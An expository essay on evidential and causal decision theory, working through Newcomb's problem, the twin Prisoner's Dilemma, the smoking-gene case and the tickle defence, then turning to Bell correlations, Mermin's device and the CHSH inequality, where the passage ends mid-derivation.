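# Evidential and causal decision theory for agents who cannot influence correlated distant events

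## Newcomb's problem and the two rules of choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard method is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and pick the act with the highest total. An act can be relevant to the probability of an outcome in two ways. It can help cause the outcome, as studying helps a student pass an exam, or it can be only evidence of something the agent cannot influence, such as a fact about the past or the choice a very similar person is making in another room. Should a correlation count in favour of an act when the agent cannot use it to cause anything?

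Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem since 1969. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs outcomes by their probability conditional on the act, so every correlation counts. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) weighs outcomes by what the act would bring about, and holds fixed its beliefs about whatever it cannot influence. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a later proposal, correlations count when they arise because the same decision procedure runs in more than one place or because somebody has predicted what it will do. The dispute extends to physics because measurements of entangled particles are correlated at any distance, although nobody can use them to send a message.

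### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, devised the problem that started the argument over the two rules. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice" and restated it five years later in *Scientific American*, where Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* included Nozick's reply to readers' letters.

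A Being has an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including choices in exactly this situation. There are two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000, and box 2 holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box 2. If the Being predicted that the agent would take only box 2, it put the million there. If it predicted that the agent would take both, or would leave the choice to a random event, it left box 2 empty. The agent knows all this, and chooses after the Being has made its prediction and either filled the box or not. (Nozick's original boxes were both opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out. Later writers usually make box 1 transparent, which changes nothing.)

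| | Being predicted "only box 2" | Being predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box 2 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One argument for taking only box 2 appeals to expected utility. Someone who takes both boxes will almost certainly leave with $1,000, because the Being will have foreseen that choice, while someone who takes only box 2 will almost certainly leave with the million.

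The other argument relies on dominance, which means that one act is better than another in every state that the choice cannot affect. The million is already in box 2 or it is not. If it is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both yields $1,000 more in either case, so by this argument the agent should take both.

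A textbook chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, develops the dominance argument by adding a friend who has seen inside the boxes and will signal the better choice. The friend will signal "take both" whether box 2 is empty or full, so the agent already knows the advice and can act on it without waiting for the signal.

Nozick found that most people were quite sure of their answer but split almost evenly between taking one box and taking both. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American*, 89 would take one box and 37 both, according to the count Gardner printed. The rest proposed ways of cheating or said the set-up was impossible. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both. In a 2020 survey cited in the wiki article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one. A committed two-boxer expects to leave with $1,000 and still thinks that taking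 both is right, as Nozick explained to readers who thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the Being.

### How a choice can be evidence

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. A conditional probability, written P(X|Y), is the probability of X given that Y is true. It equals the probability that both X and Y are true divided by the probability of Y.

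Two events can be correlated although neither causes the other, and the usual explanation is a common cause, a factor that produces both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach illustrated this with a touring theatre company, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to the example. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurant, which serves tainted food one time in ten. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 if the food is tainted and 0.1 if it is not, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%. Learning that the leading man is ill raises the probability that the leading lady is ill from 0.17 to about 0.43.

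Someone who already knows that the food was bad learns nothing about whether the leading lady is ill from the news that the leading man is sick, because the probability of her illness is 0.8 either way. The state of the food screens off the two illnesses from each other, meaning that they are independent once the state of the food is held fixed. Curing the leading man would not help the leading lady.

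Newcomb's problem can have the same causal structure. Nozick suggested picturing the Being as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brain states before predicting. The brain state then leads to both the prediction and the later choice. The choice is a symptom of the brain state, so it is evidence about what is in the box.

### Jeffrey's formula and the accuracy threshold

Richard Jeffrey gave the evidential rule its exact form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The value of an act, as Jeffrey later restated it in the chapter *Decision*, is the agent's expectation of utility conditional on the act. In the notation of the physicist Eric Cavalcanti, Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, but with V for value, this is

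V(A) = Σ P(O|A) · u(A, O)

Here A is an act, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes O, exactly one of which will occur. P(O|A) is the agent's credence in O conditional on doing A, and u(A, O) is the utility, or numerical worth to the agent, of doing A and getting O. An agent that follows EDT picks the act with the highest V. The formula contains no causal notion, so it applies equally well to propositions that nobody can make true, such as "tomorrow will be sunny". For this reason, people often describe V as a measure of how good the news that A is true would be.

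Suppose that the Being is right with probability R whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility is proportional to money. Then:

- V(only box 2) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = 1,000,000R
- V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000 = 1,000,000(1 − R) + 1,000

The two are equal when 2,000,000R = 1,001,000, which gives R = 0.5005. Above that, an agent that follows EDT takes one box.

| Accuracy R | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
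|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A predictor barely more accurate than a coin toss is enough to make the two arguments conflict, so the problem doesn't need a near-infallible Being. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) puts the general threshold for accuracy at (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot, r is somewhat above 0.001 and the threshold rises a little.

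Lewis's condition uses the average of the predictor's accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers, so it also covers predictors that are better at identifying one type than the other. For example, a Being that almost always predicts "both" might fill the box for 1.2% of those who take one box and 1% of those who take both. It would be wrong about nearly all one-boxers, yet V would be $12,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. EDT recommends taking one box whenever that choice, compared with taking both, raises the credence that the box is full by more than 0.001.

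Saying that a predictor is "right 90% of the time" is ambiguous. It could mean that 90% of one-boxers had a full box, which is the figure used in the formula, or that 90% of the people predicted to take one box did so. Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with observing that neither figure implies the other. Suppose that the Being predicts "only box 2" for 100 people out of 1,000 and "both" for the other 900, and that 90% of each group do as predicted. Then 180 people take one box, but only 90 of them, or 50%, find the million. EDT still favours one box here by a wide margin.

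Jeffrey drew a more radical conclusion from the same two figures. If an agent holds fixed both the probability of each prediction given each choice and the probability of each choice given each prediction, the probability of the choice itself is also fixed. In the example, the probability of taking one box must be 18%. In an ordinary decision, deliberation is supposed to change that probability, so Jeffrey came to doubt that Newcomb's problem, stated this way, is a decision problem at all. His worry is weaker when the agent fixes only the accuracy of the predictions given each choice, which is all the calculation above requires.

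### When dominance reasoning is safe

Everyone agrees that dominance reasoning sometimes fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. His reasoning fails because studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning requires the states in the decision table to be independent of the act, and the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory is about which kind of independence is needed.

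If the requirement is probabilistic independence, the dominance argument for taking two boxes fails, because a full box is much more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. If the table's columns are changed to "the Being is right" and "the Being is wrong", their probabilities do not vary with the act (assuming the Being predicts both choices equally accurately), but neither act is better in both columns. If the requirement is causal independence, the original columns meet it, since nothing the agent does now can fill or empty the box. Dominance then applies, and the agent takes both boxes. The probabilistic requirement corresponds to EDT and the causal one to CDT.

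Nozick stated the probabilistic requirement and then rejected it because of a case in which a man does not know whether his father is S or T. S died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, and T did not carry the gene. Anybody who inherits the gene also inherits a leaning towards scholarly life. The son must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer graduate school whether or not he is going to die young. But choosing graduate school would be evidence that S is his father. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the son should therefore play baseball to make the disease less likely. The father's identity was settled decades ago, and the choice can change only the son's estimate of it.

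The verdict on the son is compelling, but it is less clear whether it carries over to the boxes. Nozick warned that whatever makes one case easy and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. One possible difference is that the son can notice his attraction to scholarship before he chooses, and that attraction is already evidence about the gene. Once he has taken it into account, his choice may provide no further evidence, in which case EDT also lets him go to graduate school. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reports this defence for a parallel case about smoking and a cancer gene. The defence does not obviously extend to the Being, whose predictions match the agent's final choice, whatever inclinations the agent noticed beforehand. A defender of EDT can therefore agree with Nozick about the son and still take one box.

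A Newcomb-type problem is a decision in which EDT and CDT recommend different acts because an act is evidence for a good or bad state that it does not cause.

### A copy in another room

Lewis's 1979 paper is the classic reply to the view that Newcomb's problem doesn't matter because its Being is contrived. The paper starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example in game theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the name comes from a story about two prisoners that Tucker told in a lecture at Stanford. Two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

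Lewis kept that structure and changed the prizes. Each prisoner may take $1,000 or decline it, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* declines. The first figure in each cell is the agent's own payoff:

| | Other declines | Other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | $1,000,000 / $1,000,000 | $0 / $1,001,000 |
| Take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 / $0 | $1,000 / $1,000 |

The agent's own payoffs are the ones in Newcomb's table. Lewis then removes the remaining differences one at a time. In both problems the agent can take a thousand, and may also receive a million that its choice does not affect. In Newcomb's problem the million depends on a prediction, which comes before the choice only so that the agent cannot influence it. A prediction made during or after the choice would serve equally well if the agent could not affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, as long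 as some process takes place whose result *could* support one. The best such process is to simulate the agent by putting a replica of it in a replica of the situation and seeing what it does. The most readily available replica of a prisoner, though a rough one, is the other prisoner, who is in the same predicament.

If s is the agent's credence that the other will choose as it does, whichever way it chooses, the calculation from the boxes applies with s in place of R. Declining is worth 1,000,000s and taking the money is worth 1,000,000(1 − s) + 1,000. EDT therefore favours declining when s is above 0.5005, a threshold that is easy to meet if the two people have anything in common.

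How likely the two prisoners must be to choose alike before EDT favours silence depends on the payoffs. With the prison terms in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, each prisoner serves 5 years if both confess and 1 if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the silent partner serves 8. If the chance that they choose alike is 80%, the expected sentence is 4 years for confessing and 2.4 for silence, so EDT favours silence. The break-even chance is two-thirds, because confessing saves a substantial amount, one year if the partner stays silent and three if the partner confesses.

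Two conditional credences must be high: that the other prisoner will take the money given that one takes it oneself, and that the other will decline given that one declines. A prisoner who is nearly sure, on separate grounds, that both will take the money is also nearly sure that their choices will match, but declining would not make it any more likely that the other declines. The match has to rest on a likeness between the two deciders. Psychological twins, who think alike and know it, meet this condition and have become the usual form of the example.

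Lewis would take the thousand in both problems, however alike the two prisoners were, because his choice would not affect the other prisoner's. The paper argues that anyone who declines the thousand in one problem must decline it in the other. This also makes the puzzle much harder to dismiss, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are common, while predictors like the Being in Newcomb's problem are not.

### Where the correlated event can lie

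Neither problem requires the correlated event to occur at a particular time or place. In Nozick's case of the two possible fathers, it occurred before the agent was born. It can also be another run of the same program. Lewis's list of possible replicas includes "a pattern of bits in a computer". Two runs of a deterministic program on the same input give the same output, so each run's choice reveals the other's even if the machines never exchange a signal.

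Distance makes no difference either. Leslie (1991) imagines an exact double in the other half of the universe, who must do whatever Leslie does. Leslie can therefore have a bird killed there just by throwing a stone here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and grants that it is not true causation, but insists that it is just as good for getting things done. A causal decision theorist rejects that last claim. For such a theorist, as Cavalcanti notes, relativity means that an agent cannot influence not only the past but also any event so far away that light leaving the agent now would arrive too late.

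## The causal reply: counting only what an act brings about (1978 to 1991)

A causal decision theorist needs a rule that ignores the correlation with a distant double but still counts the link between studying and passing an exam. Robert Stalnaker suggested one in a letter to Lewis in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed his suggestion in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, which they circulated as a discussion paper in January 1976 and published in 1978.

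### What would happen if

Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask, of each possible act, what would happen if they did it. Their expected utility is

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) · u(A, S)

The sum runs over the possible states S, and "A > S" stands for the counterfactual "if I did A, S would obtain". Jeffrey's formula uses the credence in S conditional on A, while this one uses the credence that the counterfactual is true. Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that the change was made because these credences should track how effective A is in bringing S about. Gibbard and Harper kept V for Jeffrey's quantity, the news value of an act, and used U for their own, which measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

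The two kinds of supposition can lead to different conclusions in ordinary thinking too. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of Germany having nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who learned that Germany had them would conclude that something, perhaps sabotage, had prevented their use, since everybody knows that Hitler never used any. Someone asking what would have happened if Germany had built them would conclude that Hitler would probably have used them. V relies on the first kind of reasoning and U on the second.

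In Newcomb's problem neither choice affects what is in box 2, so an agent's credences in "if I took only box 2, the million would be there" and "if I took both boxes, the million would be there" both equal its credence that the million is there. The calculation therefore gives a full box the same weight for each act, and taking both boxes has an expected value $1,000 higher than taking only box 2.

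This result depends on how one reads the counterfactual. In an example that *Two-boxing is irrational* takes from the philosopher Kent Bach, a man known to insist on eight hours' sleep gets up at eight. He can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. This reasoning "backtracks" from a different effect to a different cause. An agent who reasons this way in front of the boxes will think that if it took only box 2, the Being would have predicted that and the million would be there. Cavalcanti notes that Terence Horgan argued for one-boxing in 1981 on the basis of this reading. *Two-boxing is irrational* allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a reading that excludes backtracking, whatever English permits. But then the formula gives a one-boxer no independent reason to take both boxes, because choosing that reading already assumes that only effects matter.

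Chance raises another problem for the formula. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to toss a coin. Perhaps neither "the coin would land heads if tossed" nor "the coin would land tails if tossed" is true. The agent's credences in these two counterfactuals then do not add up to one, and the formula gives no sensible answer.

### Dependency hypotheses

Brian Skyrms avoided the problem in 1980 by dropping counterfactuals from the formula. Skyrms separated the factors outside the agent's influence, K, from those the agent may influence, C. The calculation first finds the expected utility of the act for each possible K, using ordinary conditional probabilities for C, and then averages the results using the agent's present credences in the different Ks:

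U(A) = Σ over K of P(K) · [Σ over C of P(C|A, K) · u(A, C, K)]

For the coin, K can include the fact that the chance of heads is one half. It need not include any fact about how the coin *would* land.

Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, gave the formula in a more compact form:

U(A) = Σ over K of P(K) · V(A, K)

Here V(A, K) is the value of doing A if K is true. Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full specification of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. In Lewis's example, he can brush his cat Bruce, stroke him or leave him alone, and Bruce can purr loudly, purr softly or not purr. Under one hypothesis, brushing would get a loud purr, stroking a soft one and leaving him alone none, so the purring is under Lewis's control. Under another, Bruce would not purr whatever Lewis did. There are 27 hypotheses in all, because each of the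 three acts could get any of the three responses.

An agent can be unsure which dependency hypothesis is true, but it cannot now influence which one is. It can bring about an effect by acting, but it cannot control whether the act would have that effect. For example, Lewis may be able to make the cat Bruce purr by stroking him, but he cannot control whether Bruce is a cat that purrs when stroked.

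Lewis showed that his theory becomes Gibbard and Harper's if every dependency hypothesis is a set of non-backtracking counterfactuals, one for each act. He also read Skyrms's theory as agreeing with his own. Lewis wrote that the causal theorists shared one idea and differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Brad Armendt counted four versions, including one by Howard Sobel. He agreed that they were alike in spirit but found the differences philosophically significant. All four versions recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

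### The one term that differs

Writing the evidential formula in terms of dependency hypotheses shows exactly where the two theories part. Cavalcanti sets out the comparison, which takes five steps in the notation used here:

1. V(A) = Σ over O of P(O|A) · u(A, O). This is Jeffrey's formula.
2. P(O|A) = Σ over K of P(K|A) · P(O|A, K). This is a rule of probability that everyone accepts.
3. V(A) = Σ over K of P(K|A) · [Σ over O of P(O|A, K) · u(A, O)]. This puts the second line into the first and regroups the terms.
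4. V(A) = Σ over K of **P(K|A)** · V(A, K). The bracket in the third line is the value of A if K is true.
5. U(A) = Σ over K of **P(K)** · V(A, K). This is Lewis's formula.

The last two lines differ only in the term in bold. EDT, unlike CDT, lets the act change the agent's credence about how the world is arranged. If an act is no evidence about which K is true, P(K|A) equals P(K) and the theories agree, which is why they can agree about the student. V(A, K) already includes the benefit of studying for every K in which studying would help, so CDT counts that benefit without treating the decision to study as a sign of anything.

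Cavalcanti also identifies the assumption that K screens off the act from everything outside the agent's influence. Without this assumption, V(A, K) could still include part of the correlation that CDT is meant to exclude.

In Newcomb's problem there are two dependency hypotheses: the million is there whatever the agent does, or it is missing whatever the agent does. If the Being is right 99% of the time about each choice, V is, as before, $990,000 for taking only box 2 and $11,000 for taking both. For CDT, let p be the agent's credence that the million is there. Then

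- U(only box 2) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p
- U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

The difference is $1,000 whatever p is. An agent that trusts the Being will still let p depend on what it expects itself to do:

| Credence that it will take only box 2 | p | U(only box 2) | U(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
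| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

CDT compares the two entries in each row, while EDT compares $990,000 in the bottom row with $11,000 in the top one.

### The smoking gene

Few people have firm intuitions about near-perfect predictors, so causal decision theorists looked for a more ordinary case. In the 1950s tobacco companies suggested that smokers got cancer more often because smoking and cancer had a common genetic cause, not because smoking caused cancer. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that the companies assumed people who believed this explanation would carry on smoking. Smoking does cause cancer, but decision theorists can still ask what someone who was sure of the companies' explanation should do.

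Cavalcanti works through a version adapted from the philosopher Huw Price. A gene is present in 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. Almost everyone who has it develops lung cancer unless something else kills them first, and almost nobody without it does. Smoking doesn't change the risk for people with the gene or for people without it. Fred knows all this. He enjoys smoking but cares far more about not having cancer.

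| | Cancer | No cancer | Probability of cancer given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −99 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do not smoke | −100 | 0 | 0.02 |

The evidential values are

- V(smoke) = 0.2 × (−99) + 0.8 × 1 = −19
- V(do not smoke) = 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 0 = −2

EDT therefore recommends that Fred give up something he enjoys. Yet smoking is better for him by 1 whether he has the gene (−99 against −100) or not (1 against 0). If a third of the population smokes, then 8% of people carry the gene. If Fred uses 0.08 as his credence that he carries it, U is −7 for smoking and −8 for not smoking. The gap would be 1 for any other credence too.

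In the general pattern Lewis describes, someone can have a small good of value g, and may also suffer a great evil of disvalue e, which nothing they do now can prevent. EDT recommends declining the good whenever accepting it raises the probability of the evil by more than g/e. For Fred, accepting raises that probability by 0.18, far more than g/e, which is 1/100. Declining only shields him from bad news, and Lewis compares it to playing the ostrich. He thought a theory that recommended this "stands refuted".

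The case persuaded many people because it removes most of what made Newcomb's problem hard. There is no mysterious Being, and nobody responds to what kind of chooser Fred is. Whether Fred has the gene was settled at conception, and giving up cigarettes cannot remove it. Cavalcanti, who goes on to attack CDT, grants that most people find smoking the right choice here. The probabilities follow the same pattern as in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who agrees that Fred should smoke and accepts his conditional probabilities must either find some other difference between the two cases or give up Jeffrey's formula.

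### The tickle defence

Evidentialists can defend Fred's smoking in the same way as the choice of graduate school by Nozick's son. If the gene works by making people want to smoke, the desire that Fred notices before he decides, the "tickle", has already given him the news. Let q be his credence that he has the gene after taking the desire into account. Then

- V(smoke) = q × (−99) + (1 − q) × 1 = 1 − 100q
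- V(do not smoke) = q × (−100) + (1 − q) × 0 = −100q

Smoking is again better by exactly 1. A strong craving raises q, which may alarm Fred, but it raises q equally for both options, so EDT now agrees with CDT.

Ellery Eells gave the argument a systematic form in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). According to Eells, a common cause can make a rational agent act only by affecting the agent's reasons, meaning its beliefs and desires. If the agent knows what those are, they screen off the act from the common cause. Price reached a similar conclusion in *Against Causal Decision Theory* (1986), arguing from a familiar principle of statistical inference that a free agent cannot treat a contemplated act as evidence about the act's causes. For example, the 20% and 2% figures come from smokers and non-smokers in general, most of whom never used a theory of choice to decide whether to smoke.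 If everyone who reasons as Fred does ends up abstaining, whether or not they carry the gene, then abstaining is not evidence within that group that a person lacks it. In 1991 Price went further and proposed explaining causation itself in terms of the probabilities an agent uses when deliberating.

Lewis granted that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing one's own mind. But people who know themselves less well also need to decide what to do. Something other than their beliefs and desires may affect their choices, or they may not know how strong a desire is until they see themselves acting on it. Even a small failure of self-knowledge can matter in Fred's case, because EDT lets him smoke only if the evidence he has before choosing reduces the gap between the two cancer probabilities from 0.18 to below 0.01, a reduction of more than 94%.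 If his introspection falls short of that, EDT recommends abstaining, even though abstaining still does not protect him.

The defence is weaker still when the common cause works through deliberation. A gene might have no effect on the desire to smoke but make people more receptive to arguments for smoking. Fred could then know exactly how much he wants a cigarette and still learn something about his genes from the conclusion he reaches. If the figures for people who have deliberated with the same desires are again 20% and 2%, the evidential values are −19 and −2, as before.

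Eells answered in *Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation* (1984) that deliberation provides evidence as it proceeds. Fred can notice which way he is leaning, revise his credence about the gene and reconsider, until the act itself would give him little further evidence. This works if the gene is correlated only with the leanings Fred notices, but not if it is correlated with his final choice whatever his earlier leanings, because any uncertainty he still has about that choice is then also uncertainty about the gene. Becoming certain of what he will do would not solve the problem. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis objects to a similar proposal on the grounds that someone who is already certain is no longer deliberating. The rejected act would also have probability zero, and Jeffrey's formula assigns no value to such an act.

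Psychological twins are a clear case of a correlation that works through deliberation. Each twin knows that both want the money, but neither knows where their shared way of thinking will lead, which is why one twin's choice is such good evidence of the other's. The tickle defence therefore makes EDT look much better in medical cases but does not make it agree with CDT in every case. An evidentialist can consistently smoke in Fred's position and still decline the thousand when playing against a twin.

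### Why two-boxers are not rich

One-boxers have a taunt for their opponents, which Lewis took as his title: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Suppose that 1,000 people take only box 2 and another 1,000 take both, and that the Being is right about 99% of each group:

| | Box 2 was full | Box 2 was empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took only box 2 | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $0 each | $990,000 |
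| Took both boxes | 10 people, $1,001,000 each | 990 people, $1,000 each | $11,000 |

One-boxers are on average 90 times richer than two-boxers, even though both groups were trying to make money. One-boxers see this as about the best possible evidence for a method of choosing.

Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because for nearly all of them "there were no millions to be had". They are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had already concluded that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. The columns of the table support this reply. Two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers, both among people whose box was full and among people whose box was empty. One-boxers got more on average because their boxes were full much more often.

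*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* defends the reply with an example about hair colour. You can press one of two buttons, "blonde" or "dark", and the one that matches your hair pays a million if you are blonde and a thousand if you are dark. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but a dark-haired person would be foolish to press it, so the average winnings of a group do not settle what each member should do. A one-boxer can accept this, because people already know their own hair colour, and EDT also recommends "dark" to those who know they are dark. Players of Newcomb's game, however, do not know what is in box 2, and their choice is the best evidence they have.

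Lewis did not claim to have won the exchange. He asked whether one-boxers had at least to admit that a predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turned out to be. He regretfully concluded that they did not. Suppose that the predictor changes sides and announces that from now on he will leave a million exactly when he predicts the choice that EDT counts as irrational. Each possible answer to which choice that is leads to a contradiction:

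- If taking only box 2 is irrational by EDT, the million goes to predicted one-boxers. The agent's credence in a full box is then near 1 given one-boxing and near 0 given two-boxing, which makes one-boxing rational by EDT.
- If taking both is irrational by EDT, the million goes to predicted two-boxers, and for the same reason two-boxing becomes rational by EDT.
- If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million. Taking both is then better by $1,000, so there is no tie.

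Nobody can set up such a game. If an agent knows that a choice will bring a large enough reward, that is sufficient reason, by EDT's standard, to make it. Predicted behavior that is irrational by that standard can therefore be rewarded only if the reward comes as a surprise, and two-boxers in Newcomb's problem are not surprised. Lewis called the result a standoff, since two-boxers can consistently think that the winnings prove nothing and one-boxers that they prove a great deal.

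Some causal decision theorists try to narrow the disagreement by separating the act from the disposition behind it. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of this position, before the Being makes its prediction, CDT can recommend becoming the kind of person who takes one box, because that would help to cause the million to be there. After the prediction, CDT recommends taking both boxes, even to people who failed to prepare. On this view a good disposition can produce an irrational act. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes the idea more plausible with the case of someone who receives a reward for sincerely believing the conclusion of a bad argument. The belief is profitable, but the argument is still bad. One-boxers will doubt the comparison, because a belief has to be judged by the evidence for it as well as by its rewards, whereas the only stated aim in Newcomb's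 problem is to get money.

### What each side must accept

A one-boxer who relies on EDT must be willing to pay not to see inside the box. Suppose a friend offers to reveal the contents before the choice. An agent following EDT would then take both boxes whatever it saw, because its choice would no longer be evidence about the contents, and it knows this in advance. If the Being can foresee the effect of the friend's offer with the same 99% accuracy, agreeing to look is evidence that box 2 is empty. The agent therefore assigns an expected value of $11,000 to looking and $990,000 to not looking. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, which credits Skyrms with the point, asks students to show that such an agent would pay £500 not to be told. The information is free and relevant, and refusing it puts no money in the box. Many causal decision theorists regard this as the same ostrich policy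 as in the smoking case.

A two-boxer has to accept that people who follow CDT will leave with less and could have known this beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel held that even if the Being is infallible, someone certain of getting a million by taking one box would have done better to take both. Many people who agree with CDT when the Being is 99% reliable find this hard to believe when it is 100% reliable. The later argument over bets that CDT is said to lose starts from the same discomfort. Two-boxers need not defend the causal dominance principle, however. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2017), reject it because of counterexamples and support two-boxing with a different principle, which links rational choice to guidance and to getting the most actual value.

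CDT can also give unstable advice, as an example in Gibbard and Harper's own paper shows. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and is almost always right. If the man leans towards Aleppo, he becomes confident that Death will be there, so staying has the higher U. If he then decides to stay, Aleppo looks better. The formula uses the same credences P(K) for both acts, but those credences change as the man learns what he is likely to do. EDT avoids this instability because it evaluates each city by what he would expect if he chose it, and both look equally bad.

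Jeffrey's formula gives the same answer however one divides up the possibilities, whereas CDT works only if the agent divides them into hypotheses outside its influence. Defenders think this requirement accurately reflects what choosing involves, while critics see it as a problem still to be solved, since philosophers do not agree on what causation is. Cavalcanti stresses that a causal decision theorist needs an account of what lies outside an act's influence that applies consistently to every decision, and should take it from the best available science. The contents of a box filled yesterday and a gene present since conception are obviously outside the agent's influence. But where physicists agree on the correlation between two events and disagree about its causal explanation, a causal decision theorist may not know which credences to hold fixed.

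## What entangled particles allow and what no-signalling forbids

An entangled pair is two particles in a joint quantum state whose measured results are correlated however far apart the particles are. At each particle, an experimenter chooses what to measure (the setting) and gets a result (the reading). Physicists agree about how often the readings match but disagree about why. In 1964 John Bell, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, proved that the obvious explanation, an ordinary common cause at the particles' shared source, cannot account for everything quantum mechanics predicts.

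### Mermin's device

The physicist Mermin (1981), in *Quantum Mysteries for Anyone*, described an imaginary machine that shows the difficulty to readers who know no physics. A box sends out two particles in opposite directions, one towards each of two detectors. Each detector has a switch with positions 1, 2 and 3, and flashes either red or green when its particle arrives. Nothing but the particles connects the three parts. On every run the switches take random positions, and they can do so after the particles have left the box. Over a very large number of runs, the records show that:

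- when the two switches are in the same position, the lamps always flash the same colour;
- when the switches are in different positions, the lamps flash the same colour a quarter of the time;
- each lamp on its own is red half the time and green half the time, whatever the positions.

The perfect agreement could arise because both particles leave the box with the same instructions, such as RRG (flash red in position 1, red in position 2 and green in position 3). The particles would need instructions for all three positions on every run, because the switches might match on any run.

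There are only eight possible sets of instructions, so one can check what each would produce when the switches differ:

| Instructions | Positions 1 and 2 | Positions 1 and 3 | Positions 2 and 3 | Share that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR or GGG | same | same | same | 3/3 |
| RRG or GGR | same | different | different | 1/3 |
| RGR or GRG | different | same | different | 1/3 |
| GRR or RGG | different | different | same | 1/3 |

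Each set of instructions assigns one of two colours to each of the three positions, so at least two positions must have the same colour. The lamps must therefore agree at least a third of the time, averaged over the three pairs of different positions, however the box mixes the eight sets from run to run. A mixture could bring the rate for one pair down to a quarter, but only if another pair agreed more than a third of the time. The device's lamps agree a quarter of the time for all three pairs, so the particles cannot be carrying instructions of this kind.

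Real photons behave this way. A polariser either transmits a photon or reflects it, and for a suitable entangled pair the two results agree with probability cos²(α − β), where α and β are the angles of the two polarisers. At equal angles the results always agree. At angles 120° apart they agree with probability cos²(120°) = 1/4. Evans, Price and Wharton (2010) use this rule in *New Slant on the EPR-Bell Experiment*, whose argument about causation is discussed below.

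### The CHSH inequality

Real equipment never produces perfect agreement, so experimenters need a version of the argument that does not assume it. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published one in 1969, known as the CHSH inequality after their initials. It is the best-known Bell inequality, a limit on correlations that must hold if each reading depends only on its local setting and on a shared past independent of the settings.

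Each detector now has two settings, and every reading is +1 or −1. Let A and A′ be the readings that the near detector would give at its two settings, and B and B′ those that the distant detector would give. Gill (2014), in *Statistics, Causality and Bell's Theorem*, gives a proof that takes one line of algebra:

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

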